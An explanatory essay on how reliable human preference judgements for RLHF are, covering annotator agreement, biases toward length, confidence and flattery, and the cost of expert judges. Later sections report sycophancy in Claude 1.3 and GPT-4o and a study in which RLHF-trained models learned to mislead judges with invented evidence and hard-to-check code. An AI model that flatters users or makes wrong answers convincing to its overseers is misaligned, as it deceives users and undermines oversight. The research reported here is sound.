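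Scoring rules also affect the chance level. Bansal and colleagues gave half credit when only one side called a tie. Under this rule, annotators choosing at random, with the same proportions of ties and wins, would have scored about 55%, so the 62.7% above is a weak result.

Recent work covers longer answers. *HREF* includes answers from models with up to 405 billion parameters. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. The table applies the formula to these and earlier results. A chance level of 50% assumes that every pair has a winner.

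| Study | Who agreed, and on what | Agreement | Chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with one another, best of four | 60% | 25% | 0.47 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with annotators, most positive of four texts | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with annotators, best of four summaries | 46% | 25% | 0.28 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with one another, pairs | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
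| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with annotators, pairs | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotators with one another, pairs | 72% | 50% | 0.44 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Annotators who supplied training data | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Annotators who supplied none | 77.3% | 50% | 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with crowdworkers, pairs | 63% | 50% | 0.26 |
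| Bansal and colleagues | One annotator with the majority of three, pairs | 62.7% | about 55% | 0.17 |
| Lyu and colleagues | One annotator with the majority of three, pairs | 67.0% | 48.2% | 0.36 |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* | Experts with one another, pairs of reports | 71.4% | 50% | 0.43 |

After correcting for chance, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another at almost the same rate as Stiennon's researchers, although the raw figures were 60% and 73% of questions. Annotators, however, matched the researchers much better in Stiennon's project, and closer supervision is a likely reason.

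Careful selection of annotators doesn't always raise agreement, though. Ouyang and colleagues screened the annotators who supplied training data but not the others, and the unscreened annotators agreed with each other more often. The screening was meant to find people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful answers, and such people don't necessarily judge answers the same way.

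Agreement depends as much on which answers are compared as on who compares them. Stiennon and colleagues report agreement of about 65% for their least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs, and about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The hardest pairs were two varied samples from a single model trained by reinforcement learning, while the easiest compared a model's summary with the Reddit poster's own. On the same kinds of pairs, the researchers agreed with one another about 65% to 80% of the time. This rose to about 95% when they discussed the pairs first, but discussion can lead people to defer to a colleague as well as to correct a mistake. Choosing the best of many answers from one model involves the hardest kind of comparison, so overall agreement rates overstate how well people can do it.

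Agreement also depends on the subject, and is higher when there is something to check. In *HREF*, it ranged from 59.5% on open questions, such as whether tomatoes contain MSG, to 74.3% on reasoning about numerical data. Among the experts who judged research reports, κ was 0.50 on law and 0.48 on science and technology, but 0.37 on daily life and 0.35 on the arts.

Larger groups are unanimous less often, even when the individual judges are no worse. If each judge independently makes the more popular choice 84% of the time, two judges will agree on 73% of pairs, but five will all agree on only 42%. In UPHELD, a dataset built by Subasic and colleagues, five judges rated the content, style and reasonableness of each model reply, mostly against a reply by a professional scriptwriter. All five gave the same rating in about 25% of cases, and the average κ was 0.33. That is far better than chance,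 since five people guessing would all agree about 6% of the time on a yes-or-no question and 0.2% of the time on a five-point scale. But a single rating is still an unreliable guide to the group's view.

When nearly all judgements fall into one category, correcting for chance can make κ low even if annotators usually agree. If two annotators each call 95% of answers acceptable, they will agree on 90.5% by chance, so an observed agreement of 92% gives a κ of only 0.16. *PairPref* (2026) reports an extreme case in which annotators gave the same label in all 400 judgements, which left κ undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Such agreement is no evidence that the annotators would agree on an answer that called for a different label.

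### What 73% agreement can mean

Suppose two annotators agree on 73% of pairs. Perhaps one answer in every pair is truly better, and each annotator independently finds it with probability a. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

A = a² + (1 − a)²

An a of 0.84 gives an agreement rate of 73%. Each annotator is then right more often than the two of them agree.

The same rate can arise even if nobody makes a mistake that matters. If one answer is obviously better in 46% of pairs, and the answers in the other 54% are so close that people choose at random, agreement is 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 73%. Differences in taste can also produce this rate. If 84% of annotators always prefer short answers and the other 16% always prefer long ones, two annotators picked at random will agree 73% of the time, even though each of them is consistent.

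When annotators disagree because of independent errors, more judges or better instructions can reduce those errors. When they disagree because two answers are about equally good, the pair needs little attention, since either choice will do. If their tastes differ, a majority vote only decides whose taste the model is trained to match.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper limit for any model trained on their choices, but a model could exceed it if the experts' disagreements are independent errors. By the formula above, 71.4% agreement corresponds to an a of 0.83, so a model that always found the better report would match a single expert's choice 83% of the time. The paper's model reached 65.7%, which leaves more room for improvement than a limit of 71.4% suggests. The InstructGPT reward models predicted their annotators' choices 72.4%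 of the time, almost exactly as often as the annotators agreed with one another. They were about as good as another annotator at predicting a choice, but a different model might still do better.

### Asking the same person again

Asking people to judge the same answers twice helps to separate taste from random error, because people with settled tastes should make the same choice each time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test of this, in which people compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history. A model wrote one answer with access to details about their lives and the other without. Three days later, ten people judged some of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

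They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). Guessing would have given slightly less than 50%, because a tie on the second occasion counted as a change. They repeated their choice in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) when they had first called the answer much better, and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the overall figure could easily be 10 points too high or too low, and the difference between strong and weak preferences could be chance.

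Still, these people changed their choice about a third of the time, even though they were choosing the answer they would rather receive themselves, which nobody else was better placed to judge. If the changes were random, a person who makes their usual choice 80% of the time would choose the same answer both times with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. Some of the disagreement between annotators is therefore probably inconsistency within each of them, but the studies of agreement between people used different tasks, so we can't use them to estimate how much.

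Annotators may be more consistent when the question is less personal. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were, then rated some pairs again in reverse order after a substantial delay. Their ratings were highly stable, perhaps because similarity is easier to define than preference.

Annotators can also be consistently wrong. A layperson who thinks that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin will probably choose the same wrong answer three days later. Repeating the question reveals random errors, but it can't distinguish a stable misconception from a stable preference.

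### Agreement without accuracy

Training annotators can raise agreement substantially. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset about harmful answers, 70 full-time crowdworkers judged whether answers were harmless. At first they often disagreed with the researchers, for instance over whether an answer had to be correct to count as harmless, and over how a model should discuss gun control. Better criteria raised agreement by about 15%. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%, partly because the researchers accepted a batch of work only if agreement on the part they inspected reached 90%.

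The crowdworkers had clearly learned to apply the researchers' criteria. That is valuable if the criteria are good, but agreement would have risen in much the same way if the criteria had been bad. For example, two annotators who follow a rule to prefer the longer answer will always agree, whatever the answers contain.

Annotators can share a habit even when no rule prescribes it. Bai and colleagues noticed that crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links that did not work, though one click would have revealed this. Two annotators who favor a reply because of the same dead link will agree with each other, but both will be wrong. In *HREF*, picking the shorter answer to an open question matched the majority of three annotators 61.6% of the time, slightly more often than a fourth annotator did. The shorter answers may well have been better, but the agreement rate can't show whether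 annotators had good reason to prefer them or merely shared a taste for brevity.

The same caution applies when models judge the answers. *TaP* (2025) reports that people agreed with one another on nearly 80% of 300 pairs, with ties allowed, while models agreed with one another on more than 90%. The models may have been more careful, but they may also have learned the same habits from similar training data.

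Researchers can test judges more directly by planting flaws in some answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) altered some answers so that they deserved low scores on particular qualities, and removed annotators who repeatedly missed the problem. A separate team with more expertise and training judged 210 answers as a standard for the other annotators. All three annotators gave the same score 81% of the time, but the altered answers are a better test of whether they were doing the job, because the researchers knew what the flaws were. Simple alterations mainly catch careless annotators, however. An attentive annotator could pass every check and still miss an error that takes expert knowledge to see.

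## What a recorded preference does and does not show

Annotation software records a winner whether or not the annotator had an opinion. The Bradley–Terry formula then treats every choice as a noisy reading of how good each answer seemed to the person judging it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this is often a mistake. They draw on sixty years of research into surveys and decisions to describe four things an annotator's choice may record, only one of which is a settled preference.

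### Four things behind a click

People with a settled preference respond in much the same way a week later, or when the question is reworded. For example, an annotator who dislikes padding will keep choosing the more concise of two answers.

Some people form a preference only when asked for one, based on whatever they happen to notice. People choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate, though the two mean the same thing. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, one annotator gave the same noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another. The reply can seem balanced or evasive, and the annotator probably noticed a different side of it each time.

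A rating can also be an artefact of the task. Another PRISM annotator gave scores of 47 and 1 to the same answer, which merely repeated the user's words, probably because they read it properly only once. Vague criteria can also be interpreted differently, as when one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting. Both can apply their own meaning consistently, so asking them again will not reveal the difference.

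Finally, the annotator may have no preference to record. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially random replies. In PRISM, one annotator rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. These scores are hard to explain by a single opinion of the greeting.

Ghafouri and colleagues would discard or downweight responses that reflect no preference, rewrite questions that produce artefacts, and keep preferences formed on the spot but treat them with caution. Someone who picks answer A in 75% of settings has a weak preference for it, and a reward model can reasonably learn that preference.

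These cases are hard to tell apart. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 instances in PRISM where a person had given the same answer scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to a missing preference, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, four to artefacts and one to a real but unsettled view. These proportions don't show how common each kind is among all responses, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent ones. The labels also depend on their judgement of what a person could plausibly have an opinion about. For example, they attributed scores of 89 and 15 for an accurate reply about geocaching to a missing preference, but the annotator may have misread the reply once.

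### How much inconsistency there is

To estimate how common inconsistency is, Ghafouri and colleagues compared scores that the same person had given to similar items. A language model turned each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and prompts with close enough lists counted as similar. They counted a difference of 15 points or more on the 100-point scale as an inconsistency.

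The typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs. The inconsistency rate for the whole dataset is 19.9% (136 of 683 pairs) in the paper's main text but 54.9% (24,138 of 43,933) in an appendix, at the same similarity threshold. The higher figure is closer to the typical annotator's rate, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on either.

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared seven pairs of similar prompts. Scores differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 cases (35.7%). But the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful than the other in four of the seven pairs, so some of these differences were correct.

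The other three pairs are a cleaner test because each asked for the same thing in different words. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of 281 cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. Few people gave very different scores to two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. But scores for two wordings of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems differed widely in 24.2% of cases, and one person scored them 100 and 0.

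Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking result is that removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. For this they used another measure. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator

inconsistency = variance of scores within a theme / variance expected in a random set of that person's scores

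A ratio well below 1 means that the person gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. They compared the verdicts of all annotators with those of annotators whose ratio was below the median. This more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, so the inconsistency did not simply cancel out.

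This ratio doesn't measure whether people change their minds, though. Li and colleagues built their prompts by rewriting requests at eleven levels of harm, from benign to plainly dangerous, so two prompts about privacy can deserve very different scores. An annotator who notices this can look less reliable than one who calls everything about privacy harmful. Li and colleagues also favoured borderline cases, aiming to take 64% of the prompts from the middle three levels, where a small shift in scores is enough to change the verdict.

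It is also unclear how many verdicts changed. An appendix reports changes on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when only the more consistent annotators voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent ones did. Together these make 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine the two. The experiment does show that the choice of annotators can decide the verdict on a borderline request. It is much weaker evidence about comparisons of answers, because nobody compared answers in this dataset. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

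They also concede that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another. They are mainly concerned with questions about values, such as whether a reply is politically neutral or emotionally supportive. Their objection therefore only partly weakens the case for human judgement, since judges can still reject clearly bad answers.

Developers can check whether annotators are consistent by showing them some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is enough to detect someone who clicks at random but not to rank careful annotators, because a consistency rate measured on 20 items can easily be off by 10 percentage points or more.

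### Random clicks and shared biases

Random clicks do limited harm. Suppose 73% of the annotators who have an opinion prefer answer A to answer B, which corresponds to a gap of 1 between the answers' scores. If a fifth of all annotators click at random, the recorded share falls to 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 68%, and the gap falls to about 0.8. A still wins, and more comparisons will measure its lead more precisely.

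A bias that annotators share is worse than random error because it can lead most of them to prefer the wrong answer, and more comparisons will only reinforce that preference in the reward model.

### Confidence

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They told models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, without showing the judges these instructions. Crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

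| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the assertive answers the most accurate and the cautious ones the least, the reverse of what the researchers found. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, which probably explains why they contained fewer errors, but not why crowdworkers thought they contained more. The researchers' sample of 300 answers had about 60 in each of five styles, so their percentages are rough. They also knew what they were testing and admit that their marks are not strictly unbiased. Still, the tenfold difference on assertive answers is too large to be explained by the small sample.

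Even errors that judges notice may have little effect on the overall rating. In a separate experiment, one group marked ten kinds of error and another rated the same answers from 1 to 5 by any criteria they liked. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

General impressions also affected how crowdworkers marked errors. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed some answers beside the wrong prompt. Crowdworkers correctly marked them as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in them, even though the prompt doesn't affect whether an answer's claims are true.

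### Length

People can prefer a long answer because it explains more or only because it seems to. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the benefit of RLHF came from length. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model separately on human comparisons from WebGPT, votes for technical answers on Stack Exchange, and artificial comparisons of dialogue. Training made answers longer each time, raising the average from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT's questions.

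The researchers then compared the rewards of answers before and after training, but only within groups of similar length. The gain in reward that remained was 2% on WebGPT, 27% on dialogue and 53% on technical questions. The rest came from writing longer answers.

Next they discarded the reward model altogether and paid the model only for approaching a target length L:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

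With L set to 156 tokens for WebGPT, a 78-token answer gets a reward of 0.5 regardless of its content. The model trained on this rule beat the original model in 56% of comparisons, while the model trained with ordinary RLHF did so in 58%. On dialogue, the figures were 64% and 63%.

Other language models imitating human annotators judged these comparisons, and they may themselves favor longer answers. But length can't be the whole explanation. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model, those answers won only 48% of comparisons, even though they averaged 141 tokens and the length-trained model's averaged 118, so training for length evidently changed something else as well. People don't always prefer longer answers either, since the annotators for *HREF* tended to choose the shorter answer to open questions.

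Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, tries to correct for this in its ranking of models. Its "style control" adds the differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(s(A) − s(B) + β · (style of A − style of B))

Here s is the model's strength, and the weights β show how much votes depend on length, headings, lists and bold type. The ranking uses s alone, so a model no longer rises merely by writing longer answers. The correction doesn't separate useful detail from padding, so it removes credit for both. It also doesn't adjust for other kinds of style, such as a confident tone.

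### Agreement with the user

Models trained on human feedback often tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that Claude 1.3, when a user questioned its answer, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. To find out whether human choices encourage this, they took 15,000 comparisons from the data on helpfulness that Anthropic's crowdworkers had produced. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a weight α to each feature:

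P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(Σ αᵢφᵢ)

φ is 1 if answer A shows more of the feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal. These 23 features predicted choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. In a further test, people usually, but not always, preferred an answer that corrected a user's mistake to a well-written one that confirmed it.

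In later work, the link between preference data and flattery looks weaker still. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined comparisons from three collections, including Chatbot Arena and the Anthropic data. The preferred answers validated the user somewhat more on average, but ties were common and the size of the effect varied between collections. The differences were often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. Annotators therefore don't always reward flattery, but a model could still learn it from the cases where they do.

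### A short right answer against a long wrong one

These biases can combine. Suppose a user writes, "I've read that you can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. Who noticed it first?" One candidate answer is, "Nobody did. The wall is only a few metres wide, far too narrow to see from that distance." The other credits the crew of Apollo 11 and explains, under three headings, how the pale stone stands out against the hills. It gives the wall's length correctly and contains no hedging.

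A judge who knows or looks up the facts will probably choose the short answer. A judge who does neither must go by appearances, and the long answer is more detailed, more confident, better organised and more favourable to the user's belief. The largest effect that Sharma and colleagues found for any feature was about 6 percentage points. If each of these four advantages alone raises the long answer's chance of being chosen by that much, each adds roughly 0.24 to the gap in scores, and together they add about 1. Judges who don't check will then choose the long answer about 73% of the time.

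Now suppose that knowing the truth is worth 3 points to the short answer. Judges who check still feel the pull of the long one, so the gap in favour of the short answer is 3 − 1 = 2, and they choose it 88% of the time. If a share c of judges check, the short answer wins

0.88c + 0.27(1 − c)

of the votes. When a fifth of judges check, it gets 39%. It needs about 38% of judges to check before it draws level. Below that share, a reward model trained on these votes will learn to score the false answer higher, even though most people who looked into the matter chose correctly. The strengths in this example are invented, but it doesn't depend on anybody being careless about truth. Most of the judges simply couldn't see it on the page.

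### What happened to GPT-4o

Users are in an even weaker position than annotators to judge a model's answers to their own questions, because the model may be flattering them. Their ratings may also reflect enjoyment more than accuracy. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1.17 million answers on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit with other answers to the same questions. Highly voted answers stood out for emotional appeal and vivid expression, and tended to contain slightly less explicit reasoning.

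On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, but acknowledged that users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. It believed that this reward and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

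The tests before release relied on similar judgements. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision.

### Training a model to convince its judges

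Flattery is fairly easy to recognise once people complain about it. A model that learns to make false answers harder to detect is a more serious problem, because its developers may mistake rising approval for progress. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training can teach a model to do this without anyone intending it.

Both tasks had known answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Three to five people, working without time limits, had established the right answer. In the other, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests. There was an average of 34 tests per problem.

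Wen and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion parameters to imitate good examples, then trained them further by reinforcement learning. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one fitted to people's evaluations of arguments on the same kind of question and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model for the programming task. Judges in a pilot study had relied on two or three simple tests per program, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This rule matched the judges' verdicts almost as well as another judge's verdicts did (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63), and better than the programs' true correctness did (0.49).

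New judges then assessed answers from the models before and after reinforcement learning, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had written each answer. For the reading task, 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per question and could run the program on their own tests. Judges earned more money for correct verdicts.

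Reinforcement learning barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the judges' verdicts a good deal:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in answers approved | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluations of the same task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
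| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after, so it compares wrong answers to the same questions. In programming, approvals rose by 14.3 points and wrong verdicts by 14.4. Since correctness hardly changed, nearly all the additional approvals must have been mistakes. In the reading task with the reward based on evaluations of the same task, the judges ended up wrong more than half the time.

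The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. They invented more believable evidence, and their arguments no longer switched from one option to the other. Their programs had become harder to read, so judges had to rely more on running tests. One faulty program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the problem's full set. The model's earlier attempt was easier to read and passed 58.3% of the full set, but it failed the judge's first test.

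Wen and colleagues ruled out other explanations. Between 71% and 90% of judges, depending on the setting, made more errors on the trained model's answers, so the change was not due to a few gullible people. Judges did not put in less effort either, since those who assessed programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the flaw was in what the training rewarded.

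However, the judges had only three minutes with a passage of 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which takes about a quarter of an hour to read at an ordinary pace. They had little choice but to rely on the model's argument and whatever they could find quickly. The programming result rests on ten people and only just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.049), and the reward in that experiment imitated human checking instead of using real human choices. The models were also small by the standards of 2024. The study shows that training can exploit judges who can't check an answer properly, but not how often developers' own training does this.

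### Whether better conditions help

A developer can reply that these failures come from hurried amateurs, and that good instructions, more time, sources and expertise would correct them. This is partly right, though the evidence is better for some of these remedies than for others.

Instructions change what people pay attention to. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers who had checked an answer against a list of errors gave overall ratings that followed those errors more closely than the ratings of people who had not seen the list. But the list can't help with errors that crowdworkers miss. They reported errors in only 2.2% of the assertive answers, even though the instructions told them to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. They may have missed errors because they worked quickly. They received £0.60 per pair, and the median payment came to more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair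 took less than three minutes.

More time should help, and the reading task provides some evidence. Wen and colleagues scored judges against answers that several people without time limits had agreed on, and judges with three minutes often missed them. But one of the reading rewards was based on evaluations by people who also had no time limit, and the model trained with it still learned to mislead others. The reward model may have lost part of what these people knew, in which case even careful judgements need a reward model that can reproduce them.

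Sources helped WebGPT's annotators judge quickly, but sources help only if the judge examines them. Wen and colleagues' judges could see the original passage, yet they accepted invented statistics and quotations taken out of context. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers also favoured replies with links that didn't work.

The evidence on expertise is mixed. The researchers in Hosking and colleagues' study found far more errors than the crowdworkers, but they also took more care, so their knowledge may not explain the difference. The students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues knew the language and could run the code, but they approved almost half of the trained model's faulty programs. Wen and colleagues didn't compare judges of different ability, so their study can't show whether professional programmers would have done better.

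In the Great Wall example, better conditions would be worth paying for. If they raised the share of judges who check from 20% to 60%, the short answer's share of the votes would rise from 39% to 64%. But if training had also taught the model to write false answers that pass half of those checks, only 30% of judges would notice the error, and the false answer would win again with 55% of the votes.

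## Why human judgement gets dearer as models improve

More time, better sources and expert judges all cost money, and a useful comparison costs more as models improve. Candidate answers become harder to tell apart, old comparisons stop covering the current model's answers, and more tasks need an expert. Developers also have to check that the people they pay did the judging themselves.

### Candidates that are nearly as good as each other

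Llama 2's reward model for helpfulness was much less accurate on close pairs, and accuracy fell even more steeply for the separate safety model that Touvron and colleagues trained. The safety model predicted annotators' choices 94.3% of the time when they had called the chosen answer "significantly better", 76.3% for "better", 65.7% for "slightly better" and 55.3% when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure.

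These figures measure how well the reward model predicts annotators' choices, not how often those choices were correct. On the close pairs, annotators may have chosen almost at random, or they may have responded to real differences that the reward model missed. Touvron and colleagues suspect both.

Close pairs were also common. The safety model's accuracy over its whole test set was 64.5%. So even if every other pair was as hard to predict as the closest ones, annotators can have rated at most about a quarter of the pairs "significantly better". Only 18% of pairs in the safety data had one safe answer and one unsafe answer. In the rest, annotators had to choose between two safe answers or two unsafe ones.

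As candidates get closer, it takes more judgements to tell which is better. Suppose that a share p of judges would prefer the better answer. For its lead to stand out from chance at the usual 95% level, a developer needs roughly

n ≈ 1 / (p − 0.5)²

judgements. That is about 19 if 73% of judges prefer the better answer, 100 if 60% do and 400 if 55% do. Halving the lead quadruples the work. Nobody collects 400 judgements of a single pair, but the same arithmetic applies when a developer compares two versions of a model over many prompts.

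Llama 2's figures show that close pairs are hard to predict, but not that pairs get closer as models improve. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence for that, using a set of work tasks on which OpenAI compares models with professionals. Experts judged each model's work against a human expert's without knowing which was which, and they agreed with one another most often about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to distinguish from a person's.

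This difficulty might ease once models clearly surpass the experts, because a large gap in quality is easy to see whichever side is ahead. But on-policy candidates come from the same model, so they stay close to one another however good it becomes. Meta tried to make the two answers in each pair differ more by drawing them from different versions of the model and varying the temperature. This probably made the answers easier to judge, but also brought in some that the latest model would rarely give.

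A wrong choice does little harm when two answers are about equally good, but some pairs only look equal. When a second group of experts examined tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the human, they most often judged its work usable but weaker. In 23% of their verdicts they preferred GPT-5's work, but in about 3% they rated it catastrophic, a category that included wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. A judge has to read every pair closely to catch these failures.

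### Comparisons that go out of date

Meta collected its comparisons in weekly batches. Each batch improved the reward models, which Touvron and colleagues used to train a better chat model. A reward model can quickly lose accuracy on a new model's answers, so the team collected fresh comparisons before each new round of training.

Meta went through five versions of the model in this way. Lambert counts 14 stages of data collection, or about 100,000 comparisons per stage. The older comparisons kept some of their value. Meta had started with public preference data about other models' answers, saw no harm from it and kept it in the mixture. New data was also still helping, since the reward models became more accurate as it arrived. But a developer has to keep paying for new comparisons as long as the model keeps changing.

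Repeated collection also has to fit a timetable. Lambert says a typical contract with a data vendor lasts about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. His example of a smaller contract costs roughly $500,000. The developer and vendor spend the first weeks mainly on calibration, finding out where the instructions are unclear, and the developer can expect to discard more of the early batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model.

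A team that isn't ready to train on each batch as it arrives can't make these corrections, and may pay for comparisons of answers from a model it already distrusts. Postponing the work is difficult because vendors have a limited supply of people and plan their time weeks or months ahead, especially for mathematics and programming. Vendors also tend to serve large or famous customers first. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on data that never reaches a final model. His account is based on experience rather than a survey, but it explains why the cost per useful comparison is higher than the price per comparison.

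### Work that takes an expert an hour to judge

Even ordinary answers have become longer. Touvron and colleagues report that answers average 35 tokens in OpenAI's summarisation data, 88 in Anthropic's helpfulness data and 234 in their own. The tasks differ, but the judge always has to read both answers.

GDPval tests models on professional work from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. The finished work may be a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. The experts who wrote the tasks had an average of 14 years' experience. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, other experts in the same occupation took more than an hour on average to make each comparison.

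Experts took 109 minutes the first time they judged work on a given task, which Patwardhan and colleagues price at $86. Doing the task took 404 minutes and cost $361. These prices use the median wage in each occupation, so they probably understate what such experienced experts charge. Experts reported their own times for doing the task, though other experts checked them.

Judging took about a quarter of the time of doing the work, a larger saving than in WebGPT, where a comparison took two-thirds as long as a demonstration. But the saving disappears if an expert has to judge many candidates. If the first candidate takes an expert 109 minutes to judge and each further one takes an hour, judging six takes 409 minutes, slightly longer than doing the task from scratch. Generating another candidate takes far less time, since GPT-5 finished a task in roughly four and a half minutes, about 90 times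 faster than a person.

In the evaluation, each model attempted every published task three times, and three experts judged each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour each, the comparisons would take one person nearly a full working year.

Even with all this expert time, agreement was not unusually high. Two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons, with half credit when only one of them called a tie, which is about the same as the 72% that Stiennon's annotators reached on summaries of Reddit posts. The experts didn't necessarily judge badly, since weighing up a legal memo or a financial model is much harder, but paying for expertise and time doesn't remove disagreement. The experts also wrote detailed reasons for their choices, so a developer who uses those reasons gets more from the hour than a single preference.

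The cost led OpenAI to offer an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, though Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for them. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a later study of GDPval tasks, also used models as judges. It tested three small models in that role and found that any two gave the same verdict on 72.3% to 77.2% of comparisons, depending on the pair, but this doesn't measure how often they would agree with an expert.

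### The trade in expert judgement

Recruiting experts for this kind of work has become a large business. The best-documented company is Mercor, a San Francisco firm that hires professionals to produce training data for AI developers. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, told CNN in February 2026 that Mercor was paying its experts more than $1 million a day (Gold, *This doctor is training AI to do her job*). By August, the company said it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day (The Star, *The work of helping AI destroy work*, 2026). That averages about $930 per person per week if Mercor pays out every day.

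Dimitri Zabelin, an analyst at the market-research firm PitchBook, estimated for CNN that the whole industry was worth at least $17 billion. The Turkish news site Bianet, in *Humans in the machine*, puts Mercor's annualized gross revenue at roughly $2 billion in June 2026, without naming its source. Payments to experts of $4 million a day add up to about $1.5 billion a year. If both figures are right, developers pay about a third more for an expert's time than the expert receives.

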